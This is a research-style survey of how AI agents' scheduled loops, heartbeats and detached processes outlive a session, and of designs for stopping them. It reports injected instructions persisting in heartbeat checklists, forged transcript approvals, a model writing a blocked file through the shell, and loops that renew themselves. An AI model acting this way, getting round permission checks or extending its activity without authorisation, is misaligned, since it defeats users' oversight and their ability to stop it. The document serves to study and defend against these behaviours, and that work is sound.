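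Li and colleagues argue that instructions in a prompt can't serve as a security boundary, because the model may ignore them and other text in the context may override them. A check outside the model, such as a permission rule in the harness, applies whether or not the model follows its instructions. The session's permission mode still applies during a maintenance run, so such a rule matters most in the modes that require the fewest user approvals.

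The transcript is also a weak record of consent. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added a forged entry to a saved session and then resumed it. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI loaded the entry as a user message in all 24 runs. The researchers didn't test whether a maintenance run would act on such an entry, and forging one requires write access to the user's files. But an agent that can edit its own transcript could, in principle, forge the approval it needs.

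### What returns when a session resumes

Li and colleagues also tested what happens to permissions and schedules when a user closes a session and resumes it. In their experiment E6, the permission mode didn't return with the session in any of three cases, although they had expected it to. A scheduled task in Claude Code did return, but it didn't run within the 200 seconds they waited.

The task can therefore come back without the permission mode under which the user created it. What this means in practice depends on the mode in which the session resumes:

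- If the new mode is stricter, the task may stop at a prompt that it would have skipped before.
- If the new mode is looser, the task can do things without asking that it couldn't do when the user scheduled it.

Dropping the old mode is arguably safer because the user has to grant broad permissions again, but they may not be thinking about an old schedule when they do. Li and colleagues recommend that agents ask again about each schedule they restore. That might be tedious for someone resuming a session with twenty tasks, but a single list of restored tasks would be quick to read.

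The restored task never ran in the experiment, so the researchers didn't observe it doing anything harmful. This doesn't show that restored tasks never run. Claude Code's scheduled tasks need an open, idle session, which the tests may not have provided because they ran without the interactive interface. The lack of internet access may also have affected how Claude Code stored the task, and Claude Code deliberately delays recurring tasks, which can take more than 200 seconds.

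### Why a schedule makes injected text last

Many scheduled tasks read material that other people can write, such as emails, web pages and bug reports. In an indirect prompt injection, someone puts instructions in this material in the hope that the agent will follow them. In an ordinary session, the effect often ends when the session does. But if the agent copies the instructions into a checklist that it reads at every heartbeat, it reads them again each time, even after the original material is gone.

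Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, call this a carryover attack. They built a benchmark of 101 attacks on personal assistants in 12 areas, such as email, banking and code review. The instruction was meant to take effect at once in 35 attacks, to reach the heartbeat checklist in 30, and to reach the agent's long-term memory file in 36. The outsider could place text where the agent would read it once, but had no access to the agent or its files.

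The researchers used Nanobot, an open-source agent similar to OpenClaw, with simulated tools so that no real messages or payments went out. They recorded whether the agent stored the instruction, then started five new sessions to see whether the agent followed it. The table gives the results for the 30 heartbeat attacks.

| Model | Stored the instruction | Acted on it at the first heartbeat | Acted on it at the fifth heartbeat |
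|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The models varied widely in how often they stored the instruction in the checklist, but they usually followed it once it was there. Heartbeat attacks succeeded more often than immediate ones against Qwen3 (83% versus 57%), but less often against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

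Xu and colleagues conclude that stored instructions don't fade. Attack counts fell for three models, but only by one or two, which could be chance. The experiment's five heartbeats cover only two and a half hours at Nanobot's normal interval, so it can't show what happens after a week. Still, much fading seems unlikely, because each heartbeat starts a new session that reads the same file.

The wording of the heartbeat prompt probably contributes. Nanobot tells the model to carry out each task on the checklist "without asking for additional confirmation". That suits a checklist the user wrote, but it also means the model won't stop to ask the user to confirm an instruction that came from a stranger, as it otherwise might have.

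The researchers tested three defenses on Qwen3, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

- **A general warning to be careful with stored text.** With this in the system prompt, GLM-5 stored 1 heartbeat instruction instead of 12, and Claude stored none. Qwen3 stored 29, one more than before. Claude also did worse on its ordinary tasks during the attacks, with its score falling from 87.9% to 78.6%.
- **Permission to edit the files.** The agents could remove anything suspicious from their memory and checklist, but none ever did so during the five later sessions.
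- **A label marking stored text as untrusted.** Successful heartbeat attacks fell from 25 to 18 for Qwen3, from 12 to 5 for GLM-5 and from 3 to 1 for Claude. Most of the improvement came from storing fewer instructions, since the agents still followed most of those they had stored.

All three defenses give the model more text to weigh against the stored instruction. Xu and colleagues suggest controls outside the model instead, such as holding new checklist entries for review or limiting where the agent can send data, but didn't test them. Claude Desktop has a similar control for its own schedules. A task can use the scheduling tool to change its own timing or prompt only if the user starts the run by hand and approves the change. But the prompt is also stored in an ordinary file, so a program that can edit the file can change the next run without using the tool.

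The results come from one agent program and from models that now have successors. The researchers repeated only the memory attacks on a second program, Hermes Agent, where success rates were lower but never zero for all four models tested. They left out the heartbeat attacks because scheduling works differently in Hermes.

Better-written attacks may also succeed far more often. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 87.5% of test cases with GPT-5.4, automatically generated emails planted false memories in OpenClaw that affected its later behavior, without the user being told. Xu and colleagues' memory attacks succeeded against the same model only 8.3% of the time. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the attacks alone don't explain the gap, but the lower figure is no guarantee of safety.

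### Runs the user never hears about

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between foreground runs, which answer a message from the user, and background runs, which a scheduler starts. During a foreground run, the agent can explain what it is doing, and the user can correct it. During a background run, the system decides whether to tell the user anything. For example, a task that checks a share price every hour might send a message only when the price passes a limit.

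Few people would want 24 messages a day saying that nothing has happened, and those who got them would soon stop reading them. But silence can also mean that the task failed or did something the user would have wanted to know about. In an OpenClaw heartbeat, the model judges whether anything needs the user's attention. That judgment may also be wrong if the model has misread the situation or followed a stranger's instruction.

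The status of a finished run gives little information. For Claude's cloud tasks, "Succeeded" means the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked network requests and work the agent couldn't complete appear only in the transcript. Claude Code can read the log and explain why a nightly review did nothing, but the user first has to suspect a problem and ask.

Hermes Agent's scheduled jobs can suppress a notification, but according to Xu and colleagues, the program still saves the output to disk. Someone can therefore check a task later without getting a message about every run. The saved output doesn't necessarily list every action, though, and Zhang and colleagues expect that most users won't routinely inspect an agent's files.

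A product could instead base notifications on what a run does, sending none when the agent only reads and notifying the user whenever the agent sends a message, changes its own schedule or has an action refused. The harness handles the tool calls, so it could apply this rule without relying on the model to report what it did. Shell commands would be harder to classify, because a single script can both read and send data.

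## How far do schedules and surviving processes extend an agent's reach in time?

A one-hour session can leave behind a check that repeats for a week, a cloud task with no end date, or a script that runs indefinitely. A session's effective horizon is how long its choices keep causing new actions without further human instruction. It can be far longer than the session, because a single tool call can start something that repeats.

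An agent's reach in time has three parts, which need not match:

- how long the session's effects continue, with or without a model
- how long a scheduler keeps calling the model
- how far ahead the model plans when it chooses an action

A forgotten web server can answer requests for a month without further model calls, even if the model that started it planned no further than loading a test page. Conversely, writing a thirty-year savings plan requires the model to reason about decades, but the agent's activity may end with its reply.

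### What a one-hour session can leave behind

A ten-minute loop in Claude Code expires after seven days, so a user who spent one hour in the session can start activity that continues for 168 hours. The loop can run at most about 1,008 times in that period. Runs don't overlap, so if each took 15 minutes, the loop would run only about 672 times.

A self-paced loop expires after the same period, but its number of runs can vary more widely. If each run took almost no time, the delays Anthropic allows would permit about 168 to 10,080 runs, unless the model ended the loop sooner.

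Anthropic's hourly cloud tasks have no such expiry, so each can run 8,760 times a year, though usage caps can reduce this number. In June, Scripps AI Enablement, an online guide to AI tools, listed limits of 5 runs a day on Anthropic's Pro plan and 15 on Max. At those rates, a task could run at most 1,825 times a year on Pro or 5,475 on Max.

| What the session leaves behind | How long it can keep acting | Later model runs |
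|---|---|---|
| Endless script | Until someone stops it or the machine shuts down | None |
| Ten-minute `/loop` | 7 days | Up to about 1,008 |
| Self-paced `/loop` | 7 days | About 168 to 10,080, or fewer if the model ends it |
| Hourly cloud task | Until someone pauses or deletes it, or it loses access to something it needs | Up to 8,760 a year |

The seven-day limit applies to each loop, but the model can use the scheduling tool during a scheduled run, so a loop could in principle create its own replacement before it expires. If the model did this with probability *p* each week, the chain of loops would last 1/(1−*p*) weeks on average without any new instruction from a person. That average is ten weeks if the model renews nine times out of ten, and almost two years if it renews 99 times out of 100.

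### Effects that need no model calls

A shell script that writes the time to a file every minute adds 1,440 lines a day without using any tokens. Ash's two endless scripts in the OpenClaw study were of this kind.

A text file can also carry one session's choices into later ones, even though no process runs in between. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a simulated body on a small virtual island and let them keep notes for thirty hours. One agent had noted that throwing a rock hard enough produced extra building blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes, the average number of towers it built in an hour fell from six to two. Another agent built taller towers after the researchers removed its mistaken note that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them.

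Notes can also turn into standing instructions. In another of the OpenClaw cases, a researcher who didn't own the agents Doug and Mira asked each to remember all their conversations. Each agent started a file and added to it at every later exchange, according to Shapira and colleagues. The researcher's new messages triggered these additions, without a schedule or running script, so a list of scheduled tasks or running processes would not have shown them.

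### METR's time horizon measures something else

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model is predicted to complete with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, the researchers timed skilled people on software tasks and ran models on the same tasks.

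In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The figure doesn't mean that the model worked for almost five hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

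Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By the same reasoning, a build check that takes a person one minute is a one-minute task, even if a loop repeats it 1,008 times. A model with a very short time horizon could therefore have a very long effective horizon.

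Reliability matters more when a task repeats. Suppose each run independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful mistake, such as deleting the wrong branch. A loop that runs every ten minutes makes 1,008 runs in a week, so the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁸, or about 64%. For a task that runs hourly for a year, the chance is more than 99.9%.

Time horizons provide little information about failures this rare. METR estimates that measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

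Real failures aren't independent, however. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A nightly check that works on its first few runs may therefore be more reliable than the calculation suggests, while one with a badly written prompt may make the same mistake every night.

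A much longer time horizon wouldn't show how long an agent can work alone. METR asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project unsupervised, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR's test tasks include no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't show which is true.

### How far ahead a learner looks

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training often gives later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The learner then tries to maximize

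r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next step, and so on. If every reward is 1, the sum is 1/(1−γ), which gives a rough measure of how many steps ahead the learner looks. With γ = 0.9 it is 10 steps, with γ = 0.99 it is 100, and with γ = 0.999 it is 1,000. The limit is gradual. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

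When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a training method based on this case, calls this an "effective horizon" of one step. The term refers to what training teaches the agent to value, not how long its actions continue to have effects.

The formula has the same form as the one for a self-renewing loop, but γ is a weight on future reward, while *p* was the chance that the loop continues. An agent with γ = 0 could still start a script that runs for years.

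Steps don't correspond to a fixed amount of time. If each wake-up of an hourly loop counts as one step in training, the last wake-up of the week is 168 steps away, and with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 its reward keeps about 18% of its weight. If each wake-up instead takes 20 tool calls and each call counts as a step, the last wake-up is 3,360 steps away and its reward has practically no weight. The same schedule can fall inside or outside the learner's horizon, depending on how the developers divide it into steps.

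### The argument from myopia

A myopic agent optimizes only for reward within the current episode, the stretch of activity over which training adds up reward. An episode might be one attempt at fixing a bug. Some researchers use a stricter definition, in which the agent optimizes only for the next step.

Myopia seems to offer some protection against agents that extend their own reach, because an agent that doesn't care about next week has no reason to arrange to be active then. But the protection is limited, as the full argument shows:

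1. The agent cares only about reward in the current episode.
2. The episode ends with the session, and nothing that happens later changes its reward.
3. The agent therefore gains nothing from actions that pay off only in later sessions.
4. Starting something that outlasts the session may still be the easiest way to earn reward now.

Suppose a user asks an agent to watch a file for changes, and a grader rewards the agent if the monitoring is working when the agent replies. The agent earns the same reward whether its script runs forever or stops after an hour, and the endless script takes slightly less work to write. A myopic agent could choose the endless script even if it has no interest in what happens tomorrow.

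A myopic agent also has no reason to clean up the processes it starts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that myopic agents are more likely than agents with long-term goals to give up a type of power once they are done with it. But an agent could give up control of a background script by leaving it running. An agent that cared about the user's computer next week would have a reason to set a stopping time for the script.

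### Testing the premises

Whether an agent is myopic, meaning that it cares only about the current episode, depends partly on how developers train it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* predicts that training on tasks with many sequential steps will, by default, produce agents that aren't myopic. It also predicts that people will want such agents for long-term work such as running factories. But it notes that myopia may be easier to produce or check for than other properties of an agent's goals.

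Myopic training has its own drawbacks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda, describes methods that train an agent on a person's feedback on each action instead of a sum of future rewards. Such agents have less incentive to carry out harmful long-term plans. But the person must work out which early actions lead to good results later, which limits the agent's ability to find solutions the person wouldn't have thought of. The person also becomes responsible for avoiding long-term harm, which would include noticing that a monitoring script is set to run indefinitely.

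Whether later events can affect the reward is a separate question. If a developer scores each coding session by whether the software still works a week later, an agent that leaves a repair job running may score higher than one that leaves nothing running. Even a perfectly myopic agent, which optimizes only the current episode's score, can then have an incentive to act next week.

A grader can score a session on its predicted long-term effects without waiting for them to occur. *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether models might fake good behavior during training, argues that how far into the future training can direct a model depends on how developers evaluate the consequences of its actions, not on the length of an episode. Short sessions are therefore weak evidence that a model has short-term goals. The paper also suggests that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes goals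 that reach beyond the episode more likely, though it treats what the model would do about them as a separate question.

*MONA* trains an agent to optimize only the reward for its next action, but an overseer sets that reward by judging whether the action looks good for the future. This is meant to prevent the agent from learning multi-step tricks that the overseer doesn't understand. The agent might still schedule a week of checks because the overseer approves of the plan. Whether the schedule has an end date then depends on whether the overseer looks for one.

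A training episode may also be longer than it appears. If a conversation and all its scheduled wake-ups count as one episode, the rewards from Monday's and Friday's wake-ups are added together, so the agent has a reason to keep the loop running until Friday.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) defines an agent that plans only *N* steps ahead but keeps acting indefinitely. It claims that this agent will never start a long-term plan to build abilities that pay off only after more than *N* steps. The agent could still choose actions that pay off both within *N* steps and later. This result is for a mathematically defined agent, and a language model's behavior may not follow such a simple rule.

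This kind of agent resembles an always-on assistant with a heartbeat, a timer that regularly starts a new run. At 48 heartbeats a day, the assistant can stay active for months even if it never plans beyond its current reply.

Selection can also restore an incentive to benefit later sessions, even when training rewards only results within each episode. If a developer compares several versions of an agent over a month and keeps the one with the best overall results, versions that leave useful work for later sessions have an advantage.

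The least doubtful premise is that launching a scheduled task or long-running process is sometimes the easiest way to finish a task. An agent often can't fulfill a request such as "tell me when the build is done" before it replies, so launching one is the obvious solution.

### Do agents extend their own activity unprompted?

Shapira and colleagues point out that an OpenClaw agent trying to set up an email account could have written the remaining steps into its heartbeat checklist and worked through them over several days. The agents rarely did this. Even Ash, which had instructions to act autonomously, usually asked a person what to do next.

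The faulty scheduler is one possible reason. Some agents, including Ash, had no working cron jobs for the first few days. On February 10, during the study, the researchers installed a version of OpenClaw that fixed some of these problems, but they still saw no agent use the scheduler this way without explicit instructions.

The fix makes the software a less convincing explanation, but the study lasted only two weeks. The agents could also easily ask people for help on Discord. An agent left alone with the same unfinished task might behave differently.

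The cron job that Flux created during the nine-day relay is a partial exception, because the researcher hadn't asked for one. But it served the relay instruction, so Flux only chose a longer-lasting way to do what a person had asked.

In the main island experiment by Cloos and colleagues, thirteen agents running on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours on the island. Each was given a description of itself as curious and easily bored, but no task or goal. The agents climbed hills, built towers and invented games. One agent drew a different figure in blocks in each of 25 consecutive one-hour sessions, checking its notes each time to see what it had already made.

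However, the model often ended its turn and waited for a message, so a separate program automatically asked it to continue. Some agents took breaks by answering these messages with a single dot. In one long session, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, even though Claude Code was shortening the conversation to save space. The researchers therefore restarted the session every hour, giving the agents a five-minute warning to update the memory files.

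Each thirty-hour run was a chain of one-hour sessions joined by text files. The experiment can't show whether an agent would have arranged its own next session, because the program always did it. Stopping is also reasonable for an agent with nothing to finish, so agents with real work may not idle in the same way. Cloos and colleagues expect the automatic prompts and resets to become unnecessary as agents improve at long tasks.

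Some systems give the agent this role on purpose. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that runs continuously and has tools for scheduling its own work sessions, follow-up reminders and recurring research. By default, the system allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens per hour. When the agent reaches either limit, the system skips scheduled jobs until the allowance renews.

These limits cap the rate of activity but not its duration. They allow 480 cycles and 12 million tokens a day, which is more than the roughly 10.8 million tokens used in the whole 23-day trial. The trial involved one agent and one user, and Brady chose five episodes to illustrate what the agent could do. These episodes concern diagnosing faults and remembering earlier conversations, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would use its scheduling tools if left alone.

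A script with no end date doesn't show that an agent wants to stay active, since a myopic agent would also be expected to write such scripts. Stronger evidence would be an agent that renewed a loop after its task was complete, or started a job that was useless for the current request but helpful to a later session. Researchers could test for renewal by giving an agent a seven-day loop whose task finishes on the second day and recording whether the agent cancels the loop, lets it expire or replaces it.

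## Which designs make launched work end when the agent is stopped?

If an agent doesn't cancel a finished loop, something else has to cancel it. After a person stops an agent, its web server may keep answering requests and its cloud task may run again within the hour. Long before coding agents existed, researchers raised the related question of how a machine that accepts being switched off should treat the machines it builds.

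### What the shutdown requirement covers

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. The condition extends to whatever the system builds, so a corrigible agent should create new agents only if they are corrigible too. Nayebi (2026) calls this "corrigible progeny".

Soares and colleagues studied the problem with a simple model of a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts once more. Its score is

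- *W*, for ordinary work, if nobody presses the button
- *S*, for shutting down, if somebody does

Once the shutdown button is pressed, the agent's utility *S* equals a fixed amount *h* if its last action counts as a shutdown, and less if it doesn't. The agent gains by keeping people away from the button if *h* is too low, and by getting them to press it if *h* is too high. In the simplest version, setting *h* to the most utility the agent could have gained by working removes both incentives. However, the agent still has no particular reason to avoid creating subagents that ignore the button. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their conditions.

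The result also depends on what counts as a shutdown. An agent that exits while its web server is still running earns *h* in full if the test is only whether the agent's own program has exited, but not if the test includes everything the agent launched. Soares and colleagues assume a suitable definition and acknowledge that writing one is hard.

A shell script with no model in it does not resist being stopped. Soares and colleagues say it is easy to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button, and that problems start when an agent can consider options such as disabling the shutdown code. Ash's endless scripts in the OpenClaw study would normally have exited on the first SIGTERM, but nothing sent one when the conversation moved on. The main problem with launched work is getting the stop signal to it, because even an agent that accepts shutdown can leave a script running.

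### Ending work with its session

The simplest design gives launched work the same lifetime as the session. The harness records each process it starts and ends them all when it exits. If the scheduler is part of the same program, it stops too. Ordinary Claude Code sessions work this way, so a user who closes one doesn't normally have to remember what was running.

The harness can end only the processes it knows about, and it can't run its clean-up code if it crashes. CLI Agent Spec proposes that any command-line tool starting a background process declare it in advance, return its process ID and a clean-up command, and state a maximum lifetime, such as 3,600 seconds. The harness would save the IDs in a session file that survives a crash, so a later clean-up could end whatever was left. But this relies on every tool reporting the processes it starts. For tools that don't, the spec suggests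 only checking for leftover lock files.

This design also assumes that the session ends, but an always-on assistant such as OpenClaw has no window to close, and a background session can last for weeks.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date set at the start ends a task even if everybody forgets about it, but it does little to help someone who wants to stop the task immediately. A task with a seven-day limit that goes wrong in its first hour can keep repeating the mistake for nearly seven days.

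A loop that creates its own replacement, as described earlier, also gets around the limit. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that would prevent this if a harness applied it to schedules. Every permission has a finite lifetime τ, and an agent that passes a permission on can't extend it:

τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

If a loop starts on Monday with a seven-day limit and creates its replacement on Saturday, the replacement expires the following Monday under this rule. Without the rule, the replacement would get its own seven days and run until the Saturday after that. For work that needs longer, a controller in the architecture renews the permission at intervals and logs each renewal.

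*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) divides permission into two parts. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent and sets the most it may do, how often it runs and a hard expiry date. Each scheduled run gets its own short-lived permission after the system loads the latest policy. In the earlier example of a nightly task that merges pull requests, the team could enter Thursday's freeze as a policy, and that night's run would have to follow it despite Monday's approval.

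Both proposals limit permissions, but a process doesn't end when its permissions expire. A script could then no longer push code or call a protected service, but it could keep filling the local disk.

### Leases that someone must renew

A lease is a short time limit that its owner keeps extending. Suppose a background job has a 15-minute lease, and the agent's harness renews it every five minutes. If the last renewal is at 10:00 and the user stops the agent at 10:02, the lease runs out at 10:15 and the system enforcing it ends the job. The job can outlast the agent by at most one lease term, even if the harness crashes without sending a signal.

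*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a protocol of this kind for subagents. A subagent's authority expires within a provably limited time after its parent stops sending a regular signal, called a heartbeat. This signal shows that the parent is still running and, unlike OpenClaw's heartbeats, doesn't wake a model.

A short lease ends abandoned work quickly, but it can also end work that is still wanted. For example, if a laptop renews a 15-minute lease on a data import running on a remote server, the import would end when the laptop sleeps over lunch.

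It also matters who renews the lease. A web server that renewed its own lease would never stop. If the harness renews it automatically, the work can last as long as the harness runs. If a person has to renew it, forgotten work ends, but the person has one more request to answer.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that short-lived permissions work only where a service checks them at every use. A service that has already accepted a job may finish it without checking again.

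### Stopping a process group or a container

Quine runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process. The agent has four tools, which let it run a shell command, start a child agent, replace itself with a fresh copy, and exit. According to Ke, a user can stop an agent with `kill` or limit its resources with standard tools such as `ulimit` and cgroups, a Linux feature that limits a set of processes together.

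A Quine agent keeps its process ID when it replaces itself. In one run, an agent working through 178,000 tokens of text did this nine times to clear its context, and its original ID was still valid at the end. This avoids the problem that made Claude Code falsely report a task as stopped, which was that the task's ID referred to a wrapper.

Stopping one agent doesn't stop the agents it has started. Ke gave an agent only eight turns to search 1,000 files. The agent started ten workers, some of which started others, for a total of 36 sessions on three levels. Under ordinary Unix rules, signaling only the first process would leave the other 35 running. Signaling the whole process group would reach any that hadn't detached.

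Stopping a container ends every process inside it, including detached ones, but a container doesn't necessarily stop when the agent does. According to Brady, Springdrift runs its coding agent's programs in containers and removes stale containers when it starts up, which suggests that some outlast the program that created them.

Automatic restarts can also undo a stop, as they can in Claude Code. Springdrift checks its containers every 30 seconds and restarts any that have failed. It also runs supervisors, processes that restart crashed agents. Six of its seven specialist agents are set to "permanent", which normally means a supervisor restarts them however they ended. This helped the system get through 714 model timeouts in 23 days without manual repair, but a user who killed only one of these six agents would probably see it come back.

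A container's boundary is no help with work outside it, such as a cloud task.

### Rate and token budgets

Under Springdrift's hourly limits of 20 cycles and 500,000 tokens, the size of a cycle determines which limit applies first.

| Tokens per cycle | Cycles per hour | Limit reached first | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | Cycles | 480 cycles, 960,000 tokens |
| 25,000 | 20 | Both together | 480 cycles, 12 million tokens |
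| 100,000 | 5 | Tokens | 120 cycles, 12 million tokens |

At the full rate, 30 days come to 14,400 cycles and 360 million tokens, and nothing in the hourly limits ends the activity.

A token budget for the whole task would end it. A total of 12 million tokens would last one day at the full rate, or 12.5 days with 20 small cycles an hour. The hourly budget does have one advantage over an expiry date for each task, because all the jobs that Springdrift's agent schedules for itself share it. Adding ten jobs doesn't raise the hourly maximum.

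Neither kind of budget affects a script that makes no model calls. A limit on processor time might not stop it either, because a script that sleeps for 59 seconds of every minute uses almost none. Li and colleagues therefore call for limits on memory, processes, files and network traffic in addition to a token budget.

### Asking again when a session resumes

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) supports the recommendation by Li and colleagues that an agent should ask again about the schedules it restores. The study examined how eight agent products handle approvals and replayed old approvals on three agent systems. Permissions that users had properly granted could still be exploited after the situation that justified them had changed. Matching each approval to a narrower set of actions reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

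A harness could hold every restored schedule and show the user one list with each task's prompt, next run and permissions. It would need to build this list from a record the agent can't edit, because all three products Li and colleagues tested accepted forged transcript entries.

The check doesn't affect work that doesn't depend on a session. A cloud task keeps running whether or not the user resumes the conversation that created it.

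### Telling the model to clean up

A user can add an instruction such as "stop any server you started before you finish". The model may have information that the harness lacks, for example that a server was only for a test but the data import running alongside it should finish. The model can also shut a database down properly instead of killing it.

But if a user interrupts the agent, it gets no turn to clean up. Compaction may also have removed the instruction or the model's record of the server. A myopic agent also has no reason to clean up unless the task's grader checks whether it did.

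*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for "external kill switches", which are signals placed in web pages or tool outputs to make an agent halt. Anyone who controls what the agent reads can use one without access to the model. But the signal works only if a model reads and follows it, so it can't stop a script that runs without a model.

### The designs applied to one case

Suppose a user stops an agent at 10:00. The agent has launched a web server detached from its terminal, an hourly loop that a separate scheduler runs on the user's computer, and an hourly cloud task. The table shows what each design would do if a product used it alone and applied it as widely as possible.

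| Design | Detached web server | Local hourly loop | Hourly cloud task |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with the session | Continues if the harness has lost track of it | Stops at 10:00 | Continues |
| Seven-day expiry | Stops within 7 days if an outside timer ends it | Stops within 7 days | Stops within 7 days |
| 15-minute lease | Stops by 10:15 if an outside timer ends it | Stops by 10:15 | Stops by 10:15 |
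| Signal to the process group | Continues | Stops if the scheduler is in the group | Continues |
| Stopping the container | Stops at 10:00 | Stops if the scheduler is in the container | Continues |
| Hourly budget | Continues | Continues at a limited rate | Continues at a limited rate |
| Asking again on resume | Continues | Waits for approval after the next resume | Continues |
| Instruction to the model | Stops only if the model ended it before 10:00 | Same | Same |

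The lease works best because it doesn't require finding the launched work when the agent is stopped. But it needs one timer on the user's machine and another at the cloud provider, and both must end the work when the agent stops sending signals.

### Coordinating a shutdown

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) combines several of these designs for teams that test AI systems for dangerous behavior. The test environment records everything an agent starts, delegates or schedules in a log that agents can't change. To stop an agent, a controller uses the log to cancel running and pending tasks, turn off schedules and revoke access. The controller also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work.

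The order of shutdown steps matters because stopping an agent can start new work. Lu gives the example of a program that does the reverse of a lease, starting a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The controller has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the program provides a service that must continue, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

A separate verifier then looks for remaining processes, tasks and access. Lu points out that checking whether a process is still running is much easier than doing the agent's task, so ordinary software can do the check. In an emergency, the check should run after the stop so that it doesn't delay the stop. The article proposes this design but reports no test of it.

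Work that crosses several companies' services is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which work can continue even after a controller receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the agent's token and sees the local process exit. Another service has already accepted a message from the agent, and a remote worker can still act on it, for instance by turning a reservation into a purchase.

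In one two-part design, a central record first retires the permission behind the work, and each service then blocks new actions that rely on it. In tests, three runs that used only cancellation or only the central record let an already scheduled action through. Four runs that used both parts blocked it, including one after a restart and one with an outdated process. These runs were simulations without real providers, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how it would perform with commercial services.

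The protocol reports one of three results: the permission can no longer cause protected actions, it still can, or the result is unknown. A timeout never counts as success, and a service that offers no way to check can't receive a positive result. Many current stop buttons would have to report "unknown" under this rule.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the stop controls in software kits for building agents. Zhu and Wang report that, in these tests, tasks survived a cancellation or a timeout, actions ran twice, and effects leaked between related tasks. Khan also published a gate that checks actions outside the agent's own software.

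### Why enforcement belongs outside the model

Li and colleagues judge protections by three criteria that James Anderson set out in a 1972 report on computer security. Nothing should be able to bypass the check, the program it controls should be unable to alter it, and people should be able to verify that it works. An instruction in a prompt meets none of these criteria, so they conclude that a protection must run outside the model. By that standard, the harness or the operating system must enforce a stop.

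However, their own experiments show that an outside check covers only the routes it monitors. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but its shell tool had no such restriction. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

A check at a lower level covers more routes. Codex CLI's stricter modes use a sandbox that the operating system's kernel enforces, so a shell command can't simply avoid it. But a kernel controls only its own machine. If an allowed request creates a task on someone else's server, only that server can end the task.

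The model's behavior can still make up for a missing check. In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed a file while an agent was working on it. Most of the tools did not prevent the agent from overwriting the change, yet the model preserved it in all 99 valid runs. An instruction to clean up might also work most of the time. A sensible design lets the model shut down what it can in an orderly way and has the harness end whatever is left.

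### What a reliable stop costs

Stronger clean-up ends more of the work that people want to keep. Zhu and Wang describe a worker that serves two separate grants of permission. Stopping the worker when one grant ends would also end valid work under the other, but leaving it running could let it keep using the permission the user meant to withdraw. Their protocol keeps the worker only if it switches to the remaining permission. Lu expects that shutdowns will sometimes have to interrupt unrelated tasks because records are incomplete.

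A forced stop can also damage data. Li and colleagues note that an interruption can leave an agent's changes half-written, and they list a stop signal with a grace period among the features that agents still need. With a five-second grace period, a database that needs 20 seconds to save its data would lose some of it. A longer period avoids this but lets a harmful process run longer. Backups can limit the data lost with a shorter period. Springdrift saves a copy of the agent's records every five minutes by default, so restoring the last copy should lose only a few minutes of records, but these copies don't protect other databases the agent was using.

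Someone with 15 tasks whose leases need daily renewal would get 105 requests a week and would probably soon approve them without reading. The leases would then protect no better than having no time limit, even though the log would show that a person approved each renewal. A single weekly list would be easier to review carefully, especially if it showed what each task had done since the last approval and the system ended any task the user didn't select.

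These drawbacks suggest different defaults for different kinds of work. A harness could end background commands when the session ends, except any the user has asked to keep. Schedules on the user's machine could expire after a week, as Anthropic's `/loop` schedules do. The case for requiring a person to renew work regularly is strongest for recurring cloud tasks, which have the fewest natural stopping points.

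### Laws and official guidance

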